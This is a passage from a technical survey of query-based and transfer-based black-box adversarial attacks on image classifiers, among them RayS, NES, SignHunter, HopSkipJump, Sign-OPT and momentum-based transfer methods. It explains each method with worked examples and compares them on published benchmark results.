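Most flips take only one query. The attack first tests the new direction at the current best distance. If the label there is correct, the attack drops the flip. If the label is wrong, the attack runs a binary search to measure the new distance. In the two-pixel example, RayS starts in the direction (1, 1), which is already the best one, and finds the boundary at (0.667, 0.667). Flipping the first sign gives (0.333, 0.667), and flipping the second gives (0.667, 0.333). The model labels both points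 correctly, so RayS drops both flips after two queries.

Chen and Gu prove that a simpler version, which flips one value at a time, reaches a local optimum given enough queries. At that point, no single flip would bring the boundary closer, but flipping two values together might.

With ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, the results on ResNet-50 were:

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
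|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 3,103.5 | 2,434 |
| HopSkipJump | 19.9% | 749.6 | 183 |
| RayS | 99.8% | 574.0 | 296 |

HopSkipJump has the lowest median only because the table leaves out failed attacks, and HopSkipJump succeeded on just the easiest fifth of the images. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump were also at a disadvantage because Sign-OPT was designed for ℓ2, and Chen and Gu describe HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version as an extension of an ℓ2 method.

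RayS also showed that some defences were weaker than they had seemed. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with feature scattering, 20 steps of the white-box attack PGD left accuracy at 72.8%, while RayS reduced it to 44.5% with up to 40,000 queries. Chen and Gu suggest that a loss can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified, whereas distance to the boundary measures this directly. On a model with ordinary adversarial training, which does not have this problem, PGD was slightly stronger, leaving accuracy at 51.1% compared with 54.0% for RayS.

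Sign Flip is more loosely related to random search. It repeatedly shrinks the perturbation, then flips the signs of a few random entries and keeps the result if the classifier's label is wrong. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the attack depends on a good starting point and may do less well under ℓ2, as expected of a search over signs.

### Flipping runs instead of equal blocks

RayS cuts the direction into equal blocks regardless of the direction's values. This makes sense for a first direction of all ones, which has no pattern. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* introduces DPAttack, which starts from a patterned direction and cuts it according to that pattern.

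DPAttack's starting direction is easy to compute. The attack generates noise with the same mix of frequencies as the clean image and takes its signs. These signs form runs, which are stretches of consecutive values that are all +1 or all −1. On ImageNet, DPAttack never splits a run, which reduces about 150,000 signs to 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 runs, depending on a block-size setting. It flips groups of runs, then smaller groups, and compares two candidate flips at a time, as the earlier attack ADBA does.

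The benefit is greatest when queries are scarce. The next table gives success rates on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05, for 200 images.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The patterned start and cutting along runs help little unless combined. In a test on a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's equal blocks succeeded on 75.5% of images from both the all-ones start and the patterned start. Cutting along runs also succeeded on 75.5% from the all-ones start, which has only one run and so gives this method no advantage. Combining the patterned start with cuts along runs raised the rate to 85.5%.

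The paper's theorems all concern how well the direction matches the signs of the true gradient. One shows that drawing directions independently at random would be impractical. For a CIFAR-10 image, it would take about 1.5 × 10¹³ draws to have an even chance of finding a direction with a cosine similarity of just 0.1 to the gradient, if a constant in the bound equals one. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is about 195 and must be a misprint.) The paper applies this result to the version of RayS that changes one value at a time, but the theorem doesn't really describe that version because it improves a single direction step by step.

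A more relevant theorem compares the two ways of cutting. After any number of queries, the expected share of correct signs is at least as high with runs as with equal blocks. It assumes that the true signs form coherent blocks and that the starting direction already agrees with them slightly more often than chance. A companion result bounds the number of queries needed to recover all the signs. If the gradient's signs form K blocks, and block k has size |Bₖ| and overlaps γₖ runs, cutting along runs takes on the order of

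γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_K

queries, while equal cuts take at least on the order of the sum of log₂(n/|Bₖ|). Runs are therefore better when a typical block overlaps fewer runs than that logarithm. For the largest gradient entries on ImageNet, the paper measured about one run per block against a logarithm of 16 to 17. The theorems don't promise an adversarial example within a given number of queries, and an attack usually succeeds long before it has recovered every sign.

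## Estimating a gradient from queries

Random search uses each answer from the classifier to accept or reject a single change. An attacker can instead test many small changes to the current image and combine the answers into an estimate of the gradient before updating the image. A change that hurts the attack is then as informative as one that helps it, because the opposite change should help. The main obstacle is that an image has far more pixel values than the attacker has queries.

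### One pixel value at a time

In ZOO, Chen and colleagues estimate how fast the loss f changes with pixel value i by raising and lowering that value slightly:

ĝᵢ = (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is a change of one unit to value i alone and h is 0.0001. Comparing f(x + h·eᵢ) with f(x) instead would save almost half the queries, because f(x) is the same for every pixel. But when the loss is curved, the error of that one-sided estimate is proportional to h, while the error of the two-sided estimate is proportional to h².

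In the two-pixel example, one-sided steps give the exact gradient (−2, −1) with three queries because the margin is linear. Two-sided steps give the same gradient but take four queries.

At two queries per value, estimating one gradient of Inception-v3 takes 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore estimates only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values, uses 256 queries to estimate their slopes, updates those values and picks again. Its loss uses the logarithms of the class probabilities because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and the raw probabilities then give the attacker little information.

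The tiny step works only if the target model accepts unrounded pixel values. Neighbouring levels in an 8-bit image differ by 1/255, about 39 times h, so saving the test image in that format would erase the change.

### Random directions and the number of dimensions

NES, the method of Ilyas and colleagues, tests random directions instead of single pixels. It starts from a smoothed objective, the average of the loss F over the images x + σu, where u is Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. The gradient of this average is

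E[F(x + σu) · u] / σ,

which contains values of F but no derivatives, so the attacker can estimate it from queries. NES draws n directions and tests each one both ways:

ĝ = (1/2nσ) · Σ (F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)) · uᵢ.

Each term measures the slope along uᵢ and weights uᵢ by that slope. Testing in pairs also cancels F(x), which would otherwise multiply every random direction and add noise.

Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example draws the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), with σ = 0.01.

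| Direction u | Margins at x + σu and x − σu | Slope along u | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.47 and 0.53 | −3 | (−3, −3) |
| (1, −1) | 0.49 and 0.51 | −1 | (−1, 1) |

The average of the last column is (−2, −1), the true gradient, because any change to two pixels is a combination of two directions at right angles. An estimate from one direction alone is only rough. The estimate (−3, −3) has the right signs and a cosine of 0.949 with the true gradient, while (−1, 1) has one wrong sign and a cosine of 0.316.

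With d pixel values and n directions, the attacker learns only about the part of the gradient that lies along the tested directions. If these are random and at right angles, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

√(n/d).

An ImageNet photograph for ResNet-50 has 150,528 values, so the 15 directions that BlackboxBench uses per iteration give a cosine of about 0.01 between the estimated and true gradients. A cosine of 0.5 would take 37,632 directions, or 75,264 queries at two per direction. Zhao and colleagues compare every test with the current image, so Q directions take Q + 1 queries instead of 2Q. This nearly doubles the number of directions for the same number of queries, but raises the cosine only by a factor of about √2.

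A gradient estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.01 can still be useful, partly because the attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest by coin flip, so about 60% were right. A single step of ε = 0.05 along these signs fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

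The other reason is that the errors of successive estimates tend to cancel. With 10,000 queries, NES tests 5,000 directions. If the gradient stayed the same throughout and the attacker averaged all the results, the cosine between the average and the true gradient would be about 0.18. For a gradient with normally distributed entries, the average would get about 56% of the signs right, compared with 50.3% for a single estimate.

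### Using what the attacker already knows

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry argue that NES is close to the best method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Each test gives one linear equation for the gradient, so k tests leave most of the d unknowns undetermined. Least squares picks the shortest gradient that fits the equations, which is optimal without further information, and they prove that NES gives nearly the same estimate. Their bound is loose, because it allows a gap of order √(k/d) between quantities that are only of order k/d. The result is still plausible, because random directions in high dimensions are almost at right angles, and if they were exactly at right angles, the two estimates would point the same way.

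To do better, an attacker needs prior information, and the paper identifies two kinds. Gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so averaging the gradient within square tiles preserves much of its direction.

The paper's attack, Bandits, uses both. It keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and repeats four steps:

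1. Draw a random direction u, with one value per tile.
2. Query two images, one displaced along v + δu and one along v − δu, where δ is small.
3. Shift v towards whichever version raised the loss more.
4. Move the image a short way along v.

An iteration needs only two queries to correct v, whereas NES estimates each gradient from scratch. The results on Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ budget and at most 10,000 queries, were:

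| Attack | Failures | Average queries | Average on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, without tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Carrying the estimate over cuts queries by 30% on the images that NES solved. The average in the third column shows no reduction, but it also includes harder images on which NES failed. Under an ℓ2 budget, the full method reduced failures from 34.4% to 15.5%.

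Tiling is one way of searching in a smaller space. If the attacker draws n directions from a subspace of m dimensions, the typical cosine becomes

ρ · √(n/m),

where ρ is the cosine between the true gradient and its projection onto the subspace. The smaller space therefore helps whenever ρ is greater than √(m/d). Chen and colleagues search over perturbations of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarge them to the 299 × 299 pixels of Inception-v3. This reduces 268,203 values to 3,072, so it improves the estimate if ρ exceeds 0.107, which is not a demanding condition.

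The subspace may contain no adversarial example within the budget. In a targeted attack on a photograph of a bagel, for example, the 32 × 32 search failed. ZOO therefore moves to a 64 × 64 grid and then to finer ones when progress slows. It uses the results of the earlier search by sampling pixels more often in the regions which that search changed most.

### SignHunter: estimating only the signs

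Only the gradient's signs matter under an ℓ∞ budget, so *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) presents SignHunter, an attack that searches for them directly. For a sign vector q and gradient g, the slope along q is the sum of the products qᵢgᵢ. Each sign contributes separately, so the attacker can flip a group of signs and keep the flip if the loss rises. SignHunter does this with all the signs, then each half, then each quarter, and so on down to individual signs.

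Its tests use the full budget ε, so every test image is also a candidate adversarial example. In the two-pixel example, with ε = 0.2 and an unlucky start, it runs as follows.

| Query | Signs | Image | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−, +), start | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.7 | |
| 2 | (+, −), flip both | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.3 | keep |
| 3 | (−, −), flip the first | (0.3, 0.3) | 1.1 | undo |
| 4 | (+, +), flip the second | (0.7, 0.7) | −0.1 | misclassified |

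After about 2n queries for n pixel values, SignHunter has tested every sign individually and is at least as effective as the fast gradient sign method, provided that the slope predicts the effect of a full-sized step. Flipping the values one by one would need only n + 1 queries. SignHunter flips large blocks of values to make progress early, since an attack on a large image never gets near 2n queries.

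If each query returned the exact number of wrong signs, the answer would have n + 1 possible values and provide at most log₂(n + 1) bits. Identifying all n signs would therefore take at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries, or about 14,900 for Inception-v3. The ImageNet attacks were limited to 10,000 queries, so the successful ones presumably left many signs wrong.

SignHunter fooled a standard handwritten-digit classifier on every image at ε = 0.3, using 12 queries on average. With up to 5,000 queries per image, it also reduced the accuracy of a defended CIFAR-10 model from a public challenge to 47.16%, close to the 45.71% that a white-box PGD attack reached with 200 gradient steps. The best transfer-based entry in the challenge, which made no queries, had reduced accuracy to 63.39%.

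SignHunter's blocks consist of consecutive values, which in an image are strips of neighbouring pixels, so it probably benefits from the same similarity that Bandits exploits. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly nevertheless describe it as using no prior information about images. RayS, the label-only attack from the previous section, halves its blocks much as SignHunter does.

Like other searches over signs, SignHunter is weaker under an ℓ2 budget because it changes every pixel by the same amount. For 28 × 28 digits, an ℓ2 budget of 3 limits that change to 0.107 per pixel, whereas NES could use the same budget to change ten pixels by more than 0.9 each. On ImageNet under ℓ2, Bandits needed fewer queries than SignHunter for any success rate above about 35%.

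### HopSkipJump: the boundary's normal from labels

An attacker who sees only labels has to make such tests at the decision boundary, where the pattern of right and wrong labels shows which way the boundary faces. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. This is also the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Starting from a misclassified image, HopSkipJump repeats a cycle of three steps:

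1. **Return to the boundary.** Use binary search between the current image and the clean one, and keep the misclassified end.
2. **Estimate the normal.** Add B small random changes δu to the boundary image, one at a time. Count a wrong label as +1 and a correct one as −1, multiply each u by its count, and average.
3. **Step.** Move along the estimate, further into the misclassified region. The first step is as long as the current distance from the clean image, and later ones are shorter. If a step lands on a correctly labelled image, halve it.

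The next binary search starts from a new direction, which should reach the boundary closer to the clean image. B is 100 in the first cycle and grows with the square root of the cycle number.

In the two-pixel example, the binary search from (0.9, 0.8) ended at the boundary point (0.682, 0.636), at a distance of 0.227. Suppose the attacker tests the four axis directions there.

| Test change | Label | Contribution to the sum |
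|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | wrong | (1, 0) |
| (−0.01, 0) | correct | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0.01) | wrong | (0, 1) |
| (0, −0.01) | correct | (0, 1) |

The sum points in the direction (1, 1), while the true normal is (2, 1), so their cosine is 0.949. We can tell from the labels that raising either pixel helps, but not that the first matters twice as much. Testing other directions adds information that repeating the same four tests would not. For example, raising the first pixel and lowering the second by the same amount gives a wrong label, so the first pixel must have more effect. With all four diagonals added, the estimate has a cosine of 0.998 with the true normal.

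This difference decides whether the next step helps. If the attacker moves 0.227 along the four-test estimate and searches back towards the clean image, the new boundary point is 0.231 from that image, slightly farther than before. The attack's direction already had a cosine of 0.984, so following an estimate with a cosine of 0.949 makes it less accurate. The same step with the eight-test estimate gives a distance of 0.224, almost exactly the minimum.

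For a photograph with 150,528 values, the first 100 labels give a much worse direction, whose cosine with the boundary's normal is about 0.02. Even this direction can help. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along any direction is inversely proportional to that direction's cosine with the normal. Suppose the attack's current direction also has a cosine of 0.02. The two directions are nearly at right angles, so the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.028, and the distance to the boundary along it is 29% shorter.

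The tests have to be small and very close to the boundary. A random change of length δ moves the image only about δ/√d along the normal. If the image is farther than that from the boundary, nearly all the tests return the same label and the attacker learns little. If δ is too large, the boundary's curvature biases the result. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

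1 − 9L²δ²d² / 8‖∇S‖²,

where L measures how quickly the gradient changes and ∇S is the gradient at the boundary. They therefore make δ equal to the current distance divided by d, and continue the ℓ2 binary search until the interval is d^(−3/2) of its original length. This takes about 26 queries for an ImageNet photograph, which is modest next to the 100 or more spent on the normal.

When the labels are still unbalanced, the attack subtracts their average. If 80 of 100 tests return a wrong label, the average is 0.6, so each wrong label counts as 0.4 and each correct one as −1.6. The rarer label gets more weight, which reduces the noise in the estimate.

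Such small perturbations may be impractical on real services. At a distance of 10, the rule for δ changes each pixel value by less than 0.0000002 on average. Rounding to 8 bits would erase these changes and make every test image identical, so an attacker limited to ordinary image files would need larger perturbations and have to accept more bias in the gradient estimate.

On ResNet-50, with 100 ImageNet images, the median ℓ2 distances were:

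| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

The Boundary Attack discards a proposal that restores the correct label, whereas HopSkipJump uses both outcomes to estimate the gradient, which probably explains much of its advantage. The HopSkipJump paper reports that the untargeted attack comes close to white-box attacks after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. However, the white-box figures, such as an ℓ2 distance of 0.96, are for targeted attacks, which are harder, so the comparison favors HopSkipJump.

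The figures for the older attacks also vary a lot between papers. The Boundary Attack's median of 2.71 after 20,000 queries is much better than the average of 5.98 that Cheng and colleagues measured for it on ResNet-50 after about 123,000. A few very bad results barely affect a median, and the two papers used different samples, but neither fact seems enough to explain such a large gap.

Subspaces help label-only estimates too. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that makes its tests in a smaller space, such as one of low frequencies. In the experiments of *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, QEBA reduced the average untargeted distance after 10,000 queries from 11.65 to 3.66 on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, but only from 10.64 to 7.02 on Swin, a vision transformer. A subspace that suits one architecture may capture less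 of another's gradient.

### OPT and Sign-OPT: descending the distance

OPT, the attack of Cheng and colleagues, turns labels into a distance before it estimates any slope. It descends g(θ), the distance to the boundary in direction θ, and estimates the slope along a random direction u as

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β,

with β = 0.005. It averages the results for 20 random directions, each multiplied by its slope.

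This is the same finite difference that a score-based attack uses, but each value of g requires a very precise binary search. In the two-pixel example, the direction (0.8, 0.6) reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.22727. Turning it slightly toward u = (0.6, −0.8) gives 0.22707, a difference of 0.0002 and a slope of −0.041. An error of 0.0001 in either distance would change the slope by 0.02, or half its value. Measuring a distance to within 0.00001 takes about ten queries, even though the attacker already knows roughly where the boundary is, so 20 directions take about 200.

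*Sign-OPT* keeps only the sign of each slope, which it finds with the single query described earlier, made in the new direction at the old distance. The estimate is the sum of the random directions, each multiplied by +1 if the boundary moved away and −1 if it moved nearer. The attack then turns θ in the direction opposite to this estimate. With the 200 queries that OPT uses to test 20 directions, Sign-OPT can test 200 directions, the typical number according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. In the original experiments, Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier attacks.

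The paper also describes SVM-OPT, a more careful way of combining the measured signs. It finds the shortest vector that agrees with all of them, much as a support vector machine separates two classes. SVM-OPT performed about as well as the simple sum, so there may be little more information to extract from the same labels.

The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT is weak at realistic settings. After T iterations with Q directions each, it bounds the expected size of the gradient of g by a quantity of order

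√(d/T) + d/√Q.

More iterations shrink only the first term. The second term stays small only if Q grows with the square of d, the number of pixel values. For ResNet-50, d is about 150,000 and Q is 200, so the theorem doesn't explain why the attack works.

Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump make very similar tests. HopSkipJump's test images surround the current boundary point, while Sign-OPT's lie on the sphere centered on the clean image and passing through that point. Both attacks add up random directions with weights of +1 or −1. *Sign-OPT* reports that HopSkipJump is slightly faster at first, but that Sign-OPT catches up and ends slightly closer to the clean image.

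### ARS-OPT: adding momentum

ARS-OPT, published in December 2025, changes how the attack uses the estimate. Sign-OPT estimates the slope at the current direction θ. ARS-OPT also keeps a second direction m, which accumulates earlier updates, and each iteration has three steps:

1. Form a lookahead direction (1 − α)θ + αm, between the two.
2. Estimate the gradient of g there. One-query tests give a direction v, and a finite difference then measures the slope along v.
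3. Update θ by a step from the lookahead direction, and update m with a scaled-up version of the same estimate.

The estimate needs scaling because q directions capture only a small part of the gradient. ARS-OPT multiplies the estimate by d/((2/π)(q − 1) + 1), which makes it correct on average. For q = 200 directions and an Inception-v4 image with d = 268,203 values, this factor is about 2,100.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* proves that, for an idealised version of the algorithm, the gap between the current distance and the smallest possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that g is smooth and also convex, meaning that its value at the midpoint between two inputs is never above the average of its values at those inputs. Convexity fails even in the two-pixel example,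 where the directions (2, 1), (7, 1) and (12, 1) have distances 0.224, 0.236 and 0.241. The middle direction is the midpoint of the other two, but its distance is above their average of 0.232. The faster rate is therefore a reason to try momentum, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for real attacks.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images and report the average ℓ2 distance:

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
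|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT in a subspace | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |

Momentum helps a great deal in targeted attacks on Swin, where Sign-OPT hardly improves after the first 10,000 queries. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, ARS-OPT is slightly ahead of Sign-OPT at 2,000 queries (a distance of 46.60 against 48.23) but behind from 4,000 on. Restricting the tests to a subspace of 56 × 56 pixels reduces the distance in every column, and by more than momentum does in three of the four. QEBA, which uses a subspace but no momentum, does slightly better than either version in the first column, at 3.66. Another variant takes some of its directions from surrogate models.

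### What the missing scores cost

The two kinds of estimator follow the same plan.

| Step | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Choose where to test | any image | a point on the boundary |
| Test a direction u | slope along u | sign of the slope along u |
| Combine the tests | sum of slope × u | sum of sign × u |
| Move | along the estimate, within the budget | along the estimate, then back to the boundary |

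Decision-based attacks can use the same random directions, subspaces and momentum as score-based attacks. Dimension also affects both kinds of attack in the same way, since the cosine between the estimated and true gradients grows with √(q/d), where q is the number of queries and d is the dimension.

Knowing only the sign of each slope costs surprisingly little. With q random directions at right angles, exact slopes give an average squared cosine of q/d. The analysis of ARS-OPT shows that signs alone give

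((2/π)(q − 1) + 1) / d,

which is about 64% as much when q is large. About 157 signs are therefore as good as 100 slopes. NES spends 200 queries on 100 slopes because it tests in pairs, so at the boundary an estimate from labels can actually be cheaper. Against one-sided differences, which take 101 queries, labels cost about half as much again.

The other direct source of extra queries is returning to the boundary after each move, which adds about 26 queries per cycle of HopSkipJump on ImageNet. Neither source comes close to explaining the wide gap that Suya and colleagues found between label-only attacks and attacks with full scores.

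The calculation assumes a flat boundary, and curvature probably explains much of the remaining gap. Scores let the attacker measure slopes at the clean image and inside the budget, where the attack has to succeed. Labels give the boundary's orientation near the attack's current point, which may differ from its orientation near the clean image. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted attacks on ImageNet were still at a median distance of 72 from the clean image, so most of the labels they had collected came from parts of the boundary far from the part they needed to find.

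## Taking the gradient from a surrogate model

NES and HopSkipJump spend queries on a rough estimate of the target model's gradient. A transfer-based attacker gets an exact gradient without any queries, but it belongs to a different model. The standard way to use it is I-FGSM, described earlier, which starts at the clean image and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(f′(xₜ), y)))

for T steps. Here f′ is the surrogate, L is its loss on the true label y, and α is usually ε/T, so a pixel value that moves the same way at every step ends exactly at the edge of the budget. Later attacks mostly keep this loop and change one part of it. They alter the image that the surrogate receives, the loss, the way gradients turn into an update direction, or the surrogate itself.

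### Getting enough signs right

The surrogate's gradient only has to match the signs of the target's gradient, as the earlier two-pixel example showed. The target's margin has the gradient (−2, −1), so an attack using a surrogate gradient of (−1, −1) fools the target, while one using (−1, +1) leaves the target's margin at 0.3.

For any linear target, a full-sized step along the surrogate's signs lowers the margin by

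ε · (A − D),

where A adds up the sizes of the target's gradient entries whose signs the surrogate gets right, and D adds up the rest. That gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the first surrogate and 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2 for the second. A surrogate that was wrong about the first pixel instead would raise the margin to 0.7. Mistakes therefore cost most on the pixels that matter most to the target.

Repeating the step makes I-FGSM much better at fooling the surrogate, but not at fooling other models. Wang and colleagues measured this in their 2026 benchmark, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, ε = 16/255 and ten iterations. They tested 1,000 images on the surrogate, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The single-step method fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images and the other twelve models on 28.7% on average. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but the others on only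 21.7%. The extra steps fit the perturbation to details of ResNet-50 that other models don't share, much as a classifier can overfit its training data.

The published average success rates are 27.7% for I-FGSM, 38.3% for I-FGSM with momentum and 67.9% for GRA, which averages gradients from nearby images. These averages include the surrogate, which makes the weaker attacks look better. The last column below excludes it.

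| Attack | What it changes | Success on the surrogate | Average on the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | nothing | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| DI | input | 98.7% | 45.6% |
| SIA | input | 99.4% | 68.8% |
| OPS | input | 99.8% | 90.4% |
| FIA | loss | 98.0% | 36.2% |
| BFA | loss | 98.4% | 68.9% |
| MI-FGSM | update direction | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | update direction | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| GRA | update direction | 97.5% | 65.4% |
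| MEF | update direction | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| DRA | surrogate | 94.3% | 85.8% |

The attacks that change the input, the loss or the surrogate generally also use momentum, so their baseline is MI-FGSM's 33.1% rather than I-FGSM's 21.7%. Many also compute several gradients per iteration, while I-FGSM computes one.

Even 21.7% probably overstates how often I-FGSM succeeds, because the benchmark counts any wrong label as a success, including one the model would have given without an attack. Such errors probably account for most of I-FGSM's 39.7% against an adversarially trained model (one trained on adversarial examples to resist them), since much stronger attacks score only a few points more (SIA reaches 44.0%).

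### Changing what the surrogate sees

DI, or diverse inputs, randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before each gradient computation. Back-propagation runs through the resizing, so the result is still a gradient for the original pixels. A perturbation that works only when its pattern lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters stops working once the image shifts, so the attack tends to find patterns that still work after small changes.

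Translation invariance (TI) seeks perturbations that also work on shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, so the attack blurs a single gradient. Suppose the surrogate's loss has the gradient (2, −0.5) in the two-pixel example. A step along its signs leads to (0.7, 0.3), and the attack fails. Adding half of the neighbouring pixel's gradient to each pixel's own gives (1.75, 0.5). Both signs are then positive, and the attack succeeds. Blurring helps here because neighbouring pixels affect the target in the same direction, but it would hurt the attack if the target relied on fine detail.

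In the benchmark, TI has a higher success rate than plain momentum against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model (32.3% versus 13.3%), but a lower one against PiT, an undefended vision transformer (16.5% versus 22.5%).

SIA cuts the image into blocks and applies a different random transformation to each, so the overall layout stays recognisable while the details vary a lot. Zheng and colleagues found it the best single attack for untargeted transfer in BlackboxBench. The newer OPS combines many transformations with small random changes to the image, and leads the table above by a wide margin.

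Some of the apparent progress in this group comes from using more copies of the image. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave five input-based attacks the same number of random copies per iteration. DI, the oldest of the five, beat the others in every test, and extra copies helped every attack. The comparison predates SIA and OPS, and it used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and three convolutional networks as targets, so the ranking may not hold for transformers. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues also suggests that extra copies matter. In it, a version of DI that averages gradients over several resized copies reaches 65.5% on the twelve other models, against 45.6% for DI itself, and beats several newer methods.

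### Changing the loss

The surrogate's loss depends on the class scores from its last layer. Separately trained networks tend to differ more in that layer than in their middle layers, which respond to features such as fur, wheels or edges. Feature-based attacks therefore compute the gradient of a loss defined on a middle layer.

The feature importance-aware attack, FIA, minimises

Σ wₖ · Fₖ(x*),

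where Fₖ(x*) is the activity of feature k and wₖ is its weight. To get the weights, the attacker masks random parts of the clean image many times and averages the gradient with respect to each feature. A feature that matters only in a few of the masked copies gets a small weight, while a feature that keeps supporting the true class gets a large one. Minimising the sum then suppresses the features that matter most.

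Later methods mostly try to improve the weights. In the benchmark, FIA reaches 36.2%, barely ahead of plain momentum, while BFA, which separates features that support the true class from those that count against it, reaches 68.9%. Weighting all features equally works poorly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that an early attack using only an unweighted feature loss did worse than their baseline with no feature loss.

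Feature-based attacks also need a large perturbation budget ε to work well. For most transfer-based attacks in BlackboxBench, success rises with ε at about the same rate, but FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA do worse than the rest at small budgets and better at large ones. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a dam. At ε = 0.01, LGV changes the label to "groyne", a similar-looking structure, while the other four fail to draw the target model's attention away from the dam. They succeed at ε = 0.04. As the budget grows further, IAA's perturbation begins to look like the new class, and the label changes to "jellyfish" and then "bubble".

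Zheng and colleagues explain this by the kind of pattern the four attacks produce. Most attacks add irregular noise that raises the loss, whereas these four weaken features of the true class or move the image away from what that class normally looks like, which takes a larger change. A benchmark run only at 16/255, like that of Wang and colleagues, therefore favours such methods, and DRA's 85.8% may partly reflect this advantage.

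### Changing the update direction

MI-FGSM adds momentum. It keeps a running total of the gradients,

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁,

and moves the image along the signs of gₜ₊₁. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives each gradient the same overall size, and μ sets how quickly old ones fade.

Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example takes four steps of 0.05 and the surrogate's normalised loss gradients are (0.7, 0.3) twice and then (0.9, −0.1) twice. I-FGSM raises the second pixel twice and lowers it twice, ending at (0.7, 0.5) with a target margin of 0.1. With μ = 1, the running total for the second pixel is 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. It never turns negative, so the attack keeps raising the pixel and reaches (0.7, 0.7). A weak late reversal in a pixel's gradient, which may be peculiar to the surrogate, no longer cancels the earlier progress.

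The same memory becomes a problem in long attacks. In BlackboxBench, most transfer-based attacks level off at about 50 iterations, but the momentum methods do best at ten and get worse after that. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had already reported that momentum attacks converge within ten iterations and that continuing can reduce transfer. Zheng and colleagues attribute the decline to the accumulated gradients. If ten gradients each have a second entry of 0.3, those entries add up to 3, and it would take thirty later entries of −0.1 to cancel them, even if the image had long since moved to where the old direction no longer helped.

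Their repairs support this explanation. At 50 iterations, adjusting the step size brought three momentum attacks back to about their ten-iteration success rates or higher. Resetting the momentum to zero every few iterations had a similar effect on CWA, which attacks several surrogates and uses more than one step size. Without such a repair, an attacker who runs the attack for longer will do worse and won't know it.

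NI-FGSM uses momentum to look ahead. It computes the gradient at xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, roughly where the accumulated direction would take the image, and uses that gradient to correct the direction. A variant looks ahead using only the latest gradient. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that this variant transfers better, and that success falls as the look-ahead uses more past gradients.

This look-ahead variant is called PI, but "PI-FGSM" is also the name of an unrelated attack, the patch-wise iterative method. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues uses the name for the patch-wise method. When a pixel's accumulated change would exceed ε, that method passes the excess on to the surrounding pixels instead of discarding it. BlackboxBench's PI is a momentum method, so it is presumably the look-ahead variant. Results for "PI-FGSM" from different papers can't be compared without checking which attack the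 name refers to.

Variance tuning deals with gradients that change sharply over short distances. The attacker samples points near the current image and computes

V(x) = (average gradient near x) − (gradient at x).

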